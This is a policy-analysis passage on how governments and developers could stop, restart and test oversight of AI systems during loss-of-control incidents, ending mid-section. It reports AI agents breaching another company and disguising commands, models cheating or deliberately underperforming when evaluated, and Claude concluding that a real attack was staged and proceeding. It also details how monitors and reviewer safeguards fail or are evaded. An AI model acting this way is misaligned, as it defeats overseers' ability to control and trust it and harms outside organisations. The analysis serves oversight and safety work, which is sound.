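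The exception for testing creates a second gap. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model as well as a GPT model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which agents have plainly left once they break into another company. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and CISA could not revise the definition of a covered incident, though it could revise the other two definitions.

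Lieu's office says the bill addresses both the OpenAI breach and the Fable 5 case, but as written it may cover neither. In the Fable 5 case, people got past a model's safeguards, and nobody suggested that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. To fix the problem with internal models, the bill could base the duty to maintain a shutdown ability on training cost alone and end the testing exception as soon as a system acts outside its permitted test environment.

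### A model that hospitals depend on

The opposite difficulty arises when stopping a model could hurt people. Suppose hospitals use a model to put urgent scans at the front of the queue and draft discharge letters, and an agent based on the same model orders their medical supplies. The graduated measures in the bill would affect a hospital in different ways:

| Measure | What the developer does | What the hospital loses |
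|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits how much the model can do in an hour | Speed, unless urgent scans get priority |
| Disabling a capability | Removes the model's access to outside tools | The ordering agent, so staff place orders by hand |
| Suspending accounts | Cuts off the users or agents involved | Nothing, unless its own account is involved |
| Using an earlier version | Moves users to an older model | Some accuracy, and perhaps safety if nobody has tested the older model there |
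| Shutdown | Ends all use | All three services |

Throttling mainly gives people more time to respond. At a quarter of the speed, OpenAI's agents would have needed about 300 hours instead of 76 to reach Hugging Face's confidential data, assuming that only their own speed limited them. But the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a large slowdown would have left people too little time to react. Going back to an earlier version doesn't help if the fault comes from training data that both versions share.

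The bill requires DHS to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes rules, but not when it issues emergency orders. DHS would not have to consult health officials, and hospitals might learn of an order only after the developer had begun to carry it out. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about business continuity.

Hospitals need to know in advance how long they can manage without each AI service and what they would use instead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so countries should build resilience into the systems that depend on AI. An institute could require developers to keep a list of customers like hospitals, with a contact for each who answers at night. Customers whose work protects lives should be able to switch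 to a fallback that does not run on the same model or in the same data centre. Without a fallback, officials may hesitate to order a necessary shutdown because it would endanger patients.

### An emergency plan, in order

Chatham House warns that improvising the whole response to an AI crisis would probably take too long. Some governments have started to prepare. China issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). When a member of Parliament asked how the UK government was coordinating its preparations for loss of control, the minister, Narayan (2026), described research by the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million of funding for alignment projects, but did not name an emergency plan.

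An emergency plan can follow the usual sequence for handling a cyberattack, adapted for an AI system that may be working against the responders.

Somani and colleagues found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss-of-control risks and disagreed about the best warning signs. They recommend shared criteria, disclosure channels for developers' employees and legal protection for those who use them. To detect emergencies, an institute can begin with a list of events that must be reported by telephone at any hour, such as an agent reaching a network it was not supposed to.

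*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* distinguishes accidental incidents, such as automated systems triggering one another, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system resists control. For accidents, it recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial incidents, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

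The framework does not explain how responders would tell the two apart in the first hour, and it leaves detection and verification to later work. While responders are dealing with a single data centre, it seems safer to assume the system is adversarial, because being wrong would do only modest harm. The same assumption would be dangerous if it led someone to shut down a national network.

**Contain.** The framework has three classes of containment. Class 0 affects at most one facility. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 means emergency shutdowns of infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. The 2026 incidents needed only Class 0 measures, which a developer can take by itself. The other classes need government authority, and participants in RAND's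 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* wanted governments to agree on the thresholds for escalation beforehand.

The framework suggests moving up a class when the incident's damage exceeds roughly what the stronger measures would cause. If responders count only the damage so far, they will act too late against a growing threat. It is better to compare the harm they expect from waiting with the harm the measures would do. Delay can also make containment harder. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail once a system has gained control over significant resources.

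**Notify.** The legal deadlines for reporting an incident vary widely:

| Rule | Status | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | Applies to companies that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
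| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days |

The California deadlines come from the statute as published by CounselStack. The two shortest European deadlines come from the law firm BCLP, and the rest come from the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). The New York figure comes from The Paypers' account of that state's law.

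These deadlines suit a regulator that wants to learn from incidents, but most are too slow for one that has to help contain them. Under a 15-day deadline, a report could have arrived long after OpenAI's agents had reached Hugging Face's data. The reporting period also generally starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The days before OpenAI received an alert about its restarted tests would not have counted toward the deadline.

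Requiring developers to make an emergency call within an hour of confirming an incident would be more useful than shortening the deadline for the full report. The caller would need to say only what had happened, what the developer had stopped and who else might be in danger. Written reports could follow, as they do under the EU Code. Companies update those reports regularly and keep them for at least five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The developer should also call any organisation its agents may have reached, because that organisation has to protect itself without waiting for a regulator to read a report.

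**Restore.** Responders restore essential services first, using fallbacks that do not depend on the suspect model. They can decide later whether to bring back the model. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends removing the threat before lifting containment, because otherwise the conditions that caused the emergency return. Removing the threat may only require turning off the channel that agents used to coordinate. With an adversarial system, responders may also have to search for hidden copies. If they cannot rule these out, the surest option is to replace the affected machines, which could be very expensive.

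**Investigate.** Investigation comes last, but the evidence it needs must be preserved during every earlier step. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that by the time a company learns of an incident, the early signs are often scattered and easily lost. The European Commission therefore expects providers to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. The final account should separate what the system did from what people decided, because a better model would not have fixed OpenAI's escalation failures.

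### False shutdowns and political misuse

An automatic circuit breaker will sometimes stop a system that is working properly. Suppose 50 services each have a breaker that trips by mistake on one day in 1,000. Together they will have about 18 false shutdowns a year. If staff can check and reset a breaker in half an hour, the average service loses about 11 minutes a year. If every false shutdown lasted 18 days, as the export controls on Fable 5 did, the average service would lose more than six days a year. Sensitive breakers are therefore practical for a developer only if people can investigate and reset them quickly.

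Another worry about deliberate shutdowns is that officials may have ulterior motives. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, DHS would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, report to Congress and defend its order in court. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, therefore overstates the case in objecting that the Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". But the Act defines an incident so broadly that officials might nearly always find one. For example, if agents in ordinary use disguised some of their commands, as OpenAI's did, that might count as concealment. The proportionality requirement would then be the main limit on what DHS could order.

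This concern has already arisen in the Fable 5 case. Zafar (2026) noted in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that the Commerce Department had never explained them. The timing does not prove a political motive, and the Amazon report offers another explanation. But without a published reason, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted for security or to punish the company. They also cannot tell when officials have spared a company they favour, which is an equal misuse of the power.

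Requiring a judge's approval before a shutdown order would prevent some abuse, but a fast-moving incident might be over before the hearing. A workable compromise is to let an order take effect immediately and lapse after seven days unless a court confirms it. The government would have to give the company its evidence along with the order, and the safety institute would publish a technical finding without details that could help an attacker. Narrowing the definition would also help prevent abuse. Concealment or disobedience alone could trigger a report, but a shutdown order would require serious harm or a credible risk of it.

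### Who may restart a system, and on what evidence

The AI Kill Switch Act sets out how an order begins and how a company can challenge it, but not what would show that the system is safe to restart. The case of Fable 5 suggests how a restart might proceed without such rules. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also wrongly flags ordinary programming requests more often. Government testers examined the safeguards, and selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

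Restoring access in stages was sensible, and the new classifier addressed the reported problem. But nobody had published the standard Anthropic needed to meet. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked to "analyze and approve" the model and "ensure alignment across the US Government", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Another developer could not tell from this what evidence it would need.

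OpenAI's restart on 7 July had the opposite problem, because the company needed nobody else's agreement and its leaders did not have all the facts. A restart after a serious incident should require answers to several questions:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do people know what happened? | A timeline based on records the agents could not alter, including any gaps |
| Could the agents get back in? | New credentials, rebuilt machines and a search for leftover programs and copies |
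| Does the repair work? | An attempt by people outside the repair team to reproduce the incident safely |
| Would anyone notice a repeat? | The time at which current monitors raise an alert when staff run them on the incident's records |
| Can people stop the system again? | A successful stop after restarting with limited permissions |

The last row corresponds to the "safe mode" in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, in which a system runs only for diagnosis until people have verified that the threat is gone. For an agent, this could mean working on copies of data with no internet access. If the cause remains unknown, the developer should not redeploy the same model with the same permissions. It could use an earlier version, or limit the model to tasks in which it has no tools.

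Who may restart a system should depend on who stopped it and why. If an automatic breaker trips and the duty staff can show it was a false alarm, they should be able to reset it themselves. After a real incident, a senior executive from outside the team that wants the system back should sign the decision to restart, after the institute has seen the evidence. If the government ordered the stop, the authority that issued the order would lift it once the institute had published its finding on the listed questions.

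The order should state the conditions for a restart, so that officials cannot add new ones whenever the company meets the old ones. Once the company submits evidence that it has met them, the authority would have a fixed time, perhaps a week, to accept the evidence or name what is missing. If the authority misses that deadline, the system should stay off, but the company should be able to go straight to a judge.

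## Testing whether the protocol works

A developer can appoint reviewers, set time limits and install a stop command without knowing whether any of them would work in an emergency. An institute needs separate tests of the people, the procedure and the model, because one can fail while the others work. Tests of the people show how often reviewers catch a dangerous request. Tests of the procedure show whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it, and whether the system then stops. Tests of the model show how it behaves in the situations the testers thought of. A good result in one area can also hide a weakness in another. For example, if the model makes no dangerous requests, nobody will find out that careless reviewers would have missed them.

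### Planting requests for reviewers to catch

In a seeded test, testers plant a known number of dangerous-looking requests. The share that reviewers approve is an estimate of their miss rate, which ordinary records can't provide because nobody knows how many dangerous requests there were. The software that holds the requested actions ensures that approving a planted request has no effect.

Airports have long used this method on the officers who read baggage X-rays. Threat image projection adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-rays of some real bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. An officer who sees something suspicious presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was a test, the officer examines the bag again without the added picture, because it could also hold a real threat. At many airports, EU rules require officers who fall below a minimum detection rate to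 take more training and pass a test before they return to screening (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

Most of this can also work in an approval queue. In the staffing example, 20 reviewers handled 2,000 requests a day. One European airport planted images in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the reviewers would get 58 planted requests a day, or about three each. At three minutes per request, that would add about three hours to the team's 100 hours of daily review.

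Some of the planted requests should be harmless and deserve approval, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything gets a perfect score. If an action needs two approvers, testers should send the planted request to both and record both answers to see how often both miss the same problem.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose reviewers refuse all *n* of the dangerous requests that testers plant. Their true miss rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

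(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A team therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss | Time for a clean run at 58 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | Half a day |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 1 day |
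| 1% | 299 | 473 | About 5 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 52 days |

A rule that allows no misses often fails good teams. A team that misses 0.5% of dangerous requests, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. Allowing one miss in 473 trials gives the institute the same assurance and raises that team's chance of passing to about 32%. The institute has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because a developer that can keep adding trials until the results look good will pass more often than it should.

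Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody saw during a trial. They also apply it separately to groups such as older patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An institute should apply it separately to each type of action, because refusing 300 planted deletions doesn't show how reviewers handle requests to send data outside the company.

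The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 30 requests and use ten slight variations of each, a reviewer who catches one variation will probably catch the other nine. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variations and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With ten variations and a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials count as only about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

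A finding of "no events" also depends on how thoroughly someone looked for them, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns about drug trials. When a reviewer asks a question and then lets the request expire, it is unclear whether that counts as a catch, so testers should decide in advance.

Reviewers have done badly in published studies, so most teams will miss some planted requests. A team that misses 20 out of 100 probably has a true miss rate between 13% and 29%.

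Scores for individual reviewers need particular care because luck affects them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw over four years. It took about 100 images per officer before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Reaching 80%, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the person, took 214 images on average. At three planted requests a day, a reviewer would need about seven weeks to reach 100 and 15 weeks to reach 214. An early low score is a reason to offer the reviewer training, but not to discipline them.

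### Tests that reviewers recognise

Reviewers who can tell that a request is a test will look better than they are. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport officers rate 600 planted images, and the officers found 34% of them unrealistic. Sometimes the added object seemed to pass through something else in the bag, and sometimes it lay where no attacker would put it, as when a gun was on top of a small purse. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that officers' scores probably overstate how many real threats they would find.

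Covert tests, in which people try to carry real prohibited items through a checkpoint, support this. Buser and colleagues found that officers caught the item in 79% of 1,184 attempts, a lower rate than for planted images. Officers who did better on planted images also did better in the covert tests, so planted images are useful for comparing people or following a team over time, but they are less reliable for estimating how many real items get through.

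The error can be large. Suppose reviewers recognise a third of planted requests and refuse all of those, but catch only 70% of the rest. They will score 80% overall and seem to miss 20% of dangerous requests, when they really miss 30%. Even if they refused all 300 planted requests in a test, only 200 would be genuine trials, so the upper bound on their miss rate would be 1.5% rather than 1%.

Reviewers might recognize a planted request in an approval queue by a server name that nobody uses or a task with no history. Testers can avoid this by starting from real requests and changing the detail that matters. They can also show reviewers a mix of old real and planted requests and ask which were planted. If reviewers do much better than guessing, the test scores are too high.

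A related problem is that tests become less informative as people grow familiar with them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, detection rates rose over the four years until most officers scored near the top of the scale. By the end, it took 189 images to distinguish between officers as reliably as 93 had at the start. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, but the researchers could not tell whether officers had become more skilled or had learned the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

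Planting dangerous requests also makes them less rare, which probably keeps reviewers more alert, so a developer that plants them only during an inspection will measure only how its reviewers behave during inspections. Planting has to continue all year. The developer also has to run occasional covert tests, in which an engineer from another team gives a real agent a task that leads it to ask for something it should not be given.

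### Timed drills

Even if reviewers make no mistakes, they can fail to prevent harm if the rest of the procedure does not work. A shutdown drill runs the real procedure and times it. Testers replay the records of an earlier incident through the live monitors without telling the people on duty when they will do so. Observers record when the replayed activity begins, when the alert appears, when someone reads it, when a person with authority decides to act, and when the last agent stops. They use these records to calculate the detection, escalation and response times.

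The drill should continue until something has actually stopped, because ending it when someone says they would now give the stop command doesn't test whether the command works. Afterwards, staff who do not run the stop system should look for programs still running, credentials that still work, and copies that restarted automatically.

Stopping a live service can harm the people who use it, so a developer could first stop a small group of agents doing internal work, and later a whole service at a quiet hour. Hospitals that rely on a model should rehearse with their fallback beforehand, while the model is still available.

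The institute should judge a developer by its slowest drill rather than its average. If nine drills take 10 minutes each and one takes 110, the average is only 20 minutes, but the slowest drill would have exceeded a one-hour limit. The institute should also find out what caused the delay, which may be as simple as an outdated telephone number.

Drills are too rare to prove that a procedure is reliable. After 12 successful monthly drills, the failure rate could still be as high as 22%. Software could stop and restart a small group of agents every day, producing more than 300 trials a year. Those trials would test the stop command but not the people who have to decide to use it.

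### Tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise lets people rehearse a national emergency without causing one. Participants play the people who would have to respond, and organisers give them new information as the scenario develops.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two such exercises in April and June 2025 to test a suggestion from members of its working group on AI risk that policymakers knew little about loss of control. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held on 8 April at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants played foreign governments and American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI laboratory. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and a possible Chinese breakthrough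 to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Participants had to decide what to believe, how strongly to respond and how to contain the problem. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

The June exercise also concerned a fast-moving loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the two exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about the consequences of losing control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) concludes more broadly that monitoring and response lag well behind what current and near-future models can do. The exercises are good evidence for the lack of a plan, which participants noticed as soon as they needed one. They are weaker evidence about monitoring, because a role-play does not test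 any monitoring system. The institute also reports only what organisers and participants concluded, without measurements that a later exercise could improve on.

Other exercises revealed similar gaps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which participants advise the American president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Their advice depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, and the responses they favoured were incompatible. Many doubted that the United States could respond effectively if an AI agent was responsible, because the agent would already have spread so widely.

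In RAND's 2026 exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. Their government had publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The officials spent time debating what they were facing, and they had to rely on what the developer told them because they had no independent way to assess the model.

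An institute can learn more from these exercises by recording each decision and how long it took. When participants say they would call the developer or order a shutdown, organisers can ask them to find the phone number or the law that gives them the power. Anything they can't find then needs a deadline and someone responsible for supplying it. The next exercise can use the same scenario with different officials, to see whether the government has improved or only the people who attended the first time.

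### Testing agents across countries

Tests of the model are more useful to governments if a result from one institute means the same thing to another. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to develop common methods for testing agents. Institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity.

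The testers gave two models, one large and one smaller, 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks, in English and eight other languages. The agents worked with simulated tools, so they could not send real money or data. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with hidden harmful instructions. The rest were vague or unintentionally risky. In one, the agent had to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password.

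The rules for passing depended on the task. An agent had to refuse an openly harmful task outright, and carrying out part of it counted as a failure. When a file contained hidden instructions, an agent also failed if it refused the user's harmless request, so it could not pass by refusing everything.

Two further models graded the results, and people checked their grades. The models saw each step the agent took as well as its final message, since an agent can carry out a harmful task and then write a refusal. Seah and colleagues measured how often the models and the people disagreed. That rate matters to an institute that wants to automate its grading, especially in languages other than English, because the developer of one of the grading models claims support only for English.

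The participants cared more about methods than scores, and the design has clear limits. Simulated tools are less realistic than real ones, the testers adapted some tasks from chatbot tests, and people can disagree about a task's intent. An agent that passed all 79 fraud tasks could still fail up to 3.8% of similar ones. The exercise also tested agents without a reviewer or a stop command, so it measured how a model behaves without human control.

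### Measuring the tendency towards loss of control

In November 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, published a more direct attempt to measure the risk. Borrowing from criminology, they treat loss of control as a combination of three things: a motive that conflicts with what people want, the capability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They divided these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, cyber capability and deception, and measured them with 29 tasks on 13 frontier models. Each model's score is

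loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion.

Multiplying the factors keeps the score low if any one of them is low. A model with 0.4 for motive, 0.6 for capability and 0.5 for evasion would score 0.12. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

The researchers built 20 scenarios, each with 20 cases, to test whether the scores predict failures. In one, a shared computer was short of memory and the agent could shut down a competing program to free some. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the harmful aim and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the scores and the average failure rates was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

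That result is encouraging but uncertain. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.95. The measured correlation was 0.57 when the researchers compared individual scenarios, so the scores explain about a third of the variation at that level. The same team built both the scores and the scenarios from the same 13 aspects. In at least one scenario, the agent had instructions to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so a failure there may reflect obedience to bad instructions rather than the model's own motive.

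Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested simulations, not real losses of control, and that multiplying three factors ignores how they interact. The monitor checked each case only after the agent had finished. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in the study were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which had successors by the time the study appeared. A score of 0.12 does not mean a 12% chance of disaster, and the study does not support any particular score as a safe limit.

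The parts of the score may be more useful than the total because they can show a developer where to add safeguards. The researchers tried this on one model, Qwen3.5-27B, which failed in 32% of cases. Further training on its weakest aspects of motive reduced this to 25%. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it to 22%. An institute could ask for the same breakdown and give reviewers and monitors similar warnings.

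### When a model suspects a test

Huang and colleagues also found that the models were generally good at recognising their situation, including signs of monitoring. A model's ability to recognise that it may be undergoing a test is called evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in the institute's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help people monitor AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

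The model may have acted as it would anywhere else, even in the 96% of trials where it voiced suspicion. But testers can no longer tell from a clean result whether the model is safe or only behaves well when it suspects a test. In the worst case, only the other 4% of trials provide any evidence. A clean run of 300 would then contain 12 useful trials, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would rise from 1% to 22%. Testers would need about 7,500 trials to get back to 1%. Even that may be too few, because the model may sometimes suspect a test without mentioning it.

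Other findings make the worst case harder to dismiss. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that every frontier model cheated or tried to cheat in evaluations the UK institute published in July. It also describes research in which models deliberately underperformed when they noticed they were being evaluated. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) call such behaviour a major practical challenge for safety testing and want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

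A model can also suspect it is being tested when its actions have real effects. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in one case Claude noted in its reasoning that its plan would be an actual attack on the real internet, then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead. Software from that run ended up on 15 real systems.

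A failure in testing is still worth investigating, even if the model believed the scenario was fake. When a model passes, testers should report the cases in which it mentioned a test separately from those in which it did not. They can also make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real work, and compare the results with what monitors find in everyday use. None of these steps reveals a suspicion that the model never writes down, so an institute should not accept weaker reviewers or a slower shutdown because a model passed its tests.

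### Letting outsiders check

A developer that designs, runs and reports its own tests can choose the ones it expects to pass. In October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, inspected the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found weaknesses.

What an inspection can find depends first on access. Inspectors need to plant their own requests, attend drills without notice, and choose which records to read. The 3/*n* rule works only for a random sample, so 300 clean records picked by the developer prove nothing about the rest. Inspectors also need the exact instructions that agents received. The Institute for Security and Technology asked for these after the incidents of summer 2026, because outsiders could not tell a model's own behaviour from the effects of badly written instructions.

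The length of a visit limits what inspectors can find out. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent six days at OpenAI, and METR said it would answer specific questions rather than look for every underlying cause. At 58 planted requests a day, six days is just long enough to test whether a whole team misses less than 1% of them, but too short to repeat the test for each type of action or to see how reviewers perform after the inspectors leave.

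An independent inspector can choose what to investigate and publish an unwelcome conclusion without the developer's approval. The national institute should accept similar inspection of its own tests, because testing can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its AI agents acted against real people. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after making the changes promised in its incident report (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

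Some redaction is reasonable, since a full report could help attackers or competitors. But readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic had to take much of its reasoning on trust. It would be fairer to give the institute the complete report and to publish a version that lists the general subject of each deletion and states whether the conclusion depends on it. If a deletion would mislead readers, the inspector should be free to keep its own name off the report.

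### A test plan

An institute could begin with the following requirements and adjust the numbers as results come in.

| Test | How often | Pass mark | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted requests, for the whole approval step | All year, with a result each quarter | A miss rate under 1% for actions that need two approvers, and under 10% for others | A real dangerous approval, a new screen layout, or a quarter more requests per reviewer |
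| Planted requests, for each reviewer | All year, judged on the latest 100 | At least 80 refused | A lower score, after training, or a long absence |
| Staged alert | Monthly and without notice, often at night | Someone reads it within 5 minutes, and the agents pause within 30 unless someone can explain it | A change to the monitors or the duty team, or a missed alert |
| Shutdown | Daily for a small group of agents, twice a year for a whole service | Every copy stops within the time limit and no old credential still works | A new data centre, a change to the stop system, or a failed stop |
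| Tabletop exercise | Yearly, with government and major customers | Every decision has a named person with the power to make it, and the last exercise's gaps are closed | A new law, new leadership or a real emergency |
| Model tests | Before internal use of each new version | No serious unauthorised action, with separate results for cases in which the model mentions a test | New training, new tools or wider permissions |
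| Outside inspection | Yearly | No serious finding left open, and no refusal of access | A serious incident or a credible warning from staff |

Producing the quarterly result for the most serious actions is realistic. If these actions make up a tenth of the 2,000 daily requests, planting tests at the airport's rate would give about six a day, or 300 in 50 working days. Separate results for each type of action would take longer.

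The pass mark for reviewers is lower than the 88% of planted images that officers found at the airport Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, but far higher than what the testers in Anthropic's experiment achieved. Two reviewers who each catch 80% of dangerous requests would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated, so a developer can meet the 1% mark only if automated screening catches most of the requests they both miss. A developer that cannot meet it should not let its agents take the action.

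After a failure, the developer should have to identify the cause and correct it before trying again. A team that misses 1% of dangerous requests has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, but if it can take the test ten times, its chance of passing at least once is 40%. The institute should therefore see the result of every attempt, including those the developer abandoned.

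## Estimating how much risk the protocol removes

These tests measure how often reviewers miss the dangerous requests they see. To estimate how much risk the protocol removes, an institute also needs to know how many dangerous actions never reach a reviewer.

Coverage, *c*, is the share of dangerous actions that reach a safeguard. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of those actions that the safeguard lets through. Together they give

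share that gets through = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*.

Suppose agents attempt 100 dangerous actions, coverage is 90%, and reviewers miss 5% of what they see. Ten actions never reach a reviewer. Of the other 90, reviewers let through 4.5 on average, so 14.5 get through in all. The approval step cuts successful dangerous actions about sevenfold.

Even perfect reviewers would leave ten of the 100, whereas sending all 100 to the existing reviewers would leave five. Wider coverage therefore helps more than better reviewers in this example. With careless reviewers, the opposite is true:

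| Coverage | Miss rate | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 14.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 12.3% |
| 95% | 5% | 9.8% |
| 90% | 86% | 87.4% |
| 90% | 43% | 48.7% |
| 95% | 86% | 86.7% |

The 86% is roughly what Anthropic measured when it planted dangerous commands among testers' permission prompts. A developer should first compare 1 − *c* with *c* × *m* and work on the larger.

Coverage is harder to measure than the miss rate. Testers who put planted requests straight into the approval queue learn nothing about actions that bypass it. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, so coverage was zero and the monitors' miss rate made no difference.

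An institute can estimate what share of dangerous actions the approval step catches by comparing its refusals with the results of a separate search. Suppose reviewers refuse 40 dangerous actions in a year. Auditors then search the full logs without knowing which actions were refused, and find 20 dangerous attempts, 10 of which are among the 40. Reviewers caught half of what the auditors found, so their 40 refusals are probably about half of all dangerous attempts, which puts the total at about 80. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way when they cannot catch every animal. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If reviewers and auditors both notice mainly the obvious cases, the true total is higher than 80.

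### When safeguards fail together

A developer usually has several safeguards, such as software that screens requests, a reviewer, and a monitor that can pause the agent. If each misses 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are unrelated, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of dangerous actions get past all three.

A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose each of three safeguards misses 10% of dangerous actions, and a tenth of those misses come from a cause that defeats all three. The shared cause then lets through 1% of dangerous actions. Separate failures, at 9% for each safeguard, let through about 0.07% more. The total is about 1.1%, almost 11 times the 0.1% that would get through if the safeguards failed independently.

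| Arrangement | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.1% |
| Three safeguards, a tenth of failures shared | 1.1% |
| Four safeguards, a tenth of failures shared | 1.0% |
| Three safeguards, a twentieth of failures shared | 0.6% |

Adding a fourth safeguard barely reduces the total risk, because the cause that makes the other three fail together makes it fail too. Finding and removing half of these shared failures nearly halves the risk.

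Safeguards for AI agents can fail together in many ways. The screening software, the reviewer and the monitor may all rely on a record that the agent can make misleading. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots, and a deadline can rush everyone on duty. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused few of the planted commands that the screening software had missed.

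A gap in coverage can also defeat every safeguard at once. Suppose three safeguards use the same record, and 10% of dangerous actions never appear in it. Even if each safeguard independently misses only 10% of the dangerous actions that are recorded, about 10.1% of all dangerous actions will get through. A developer should therefore check that each safeguard gets its information separately before multiplying their miss rates.

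### How chemical plants count on people

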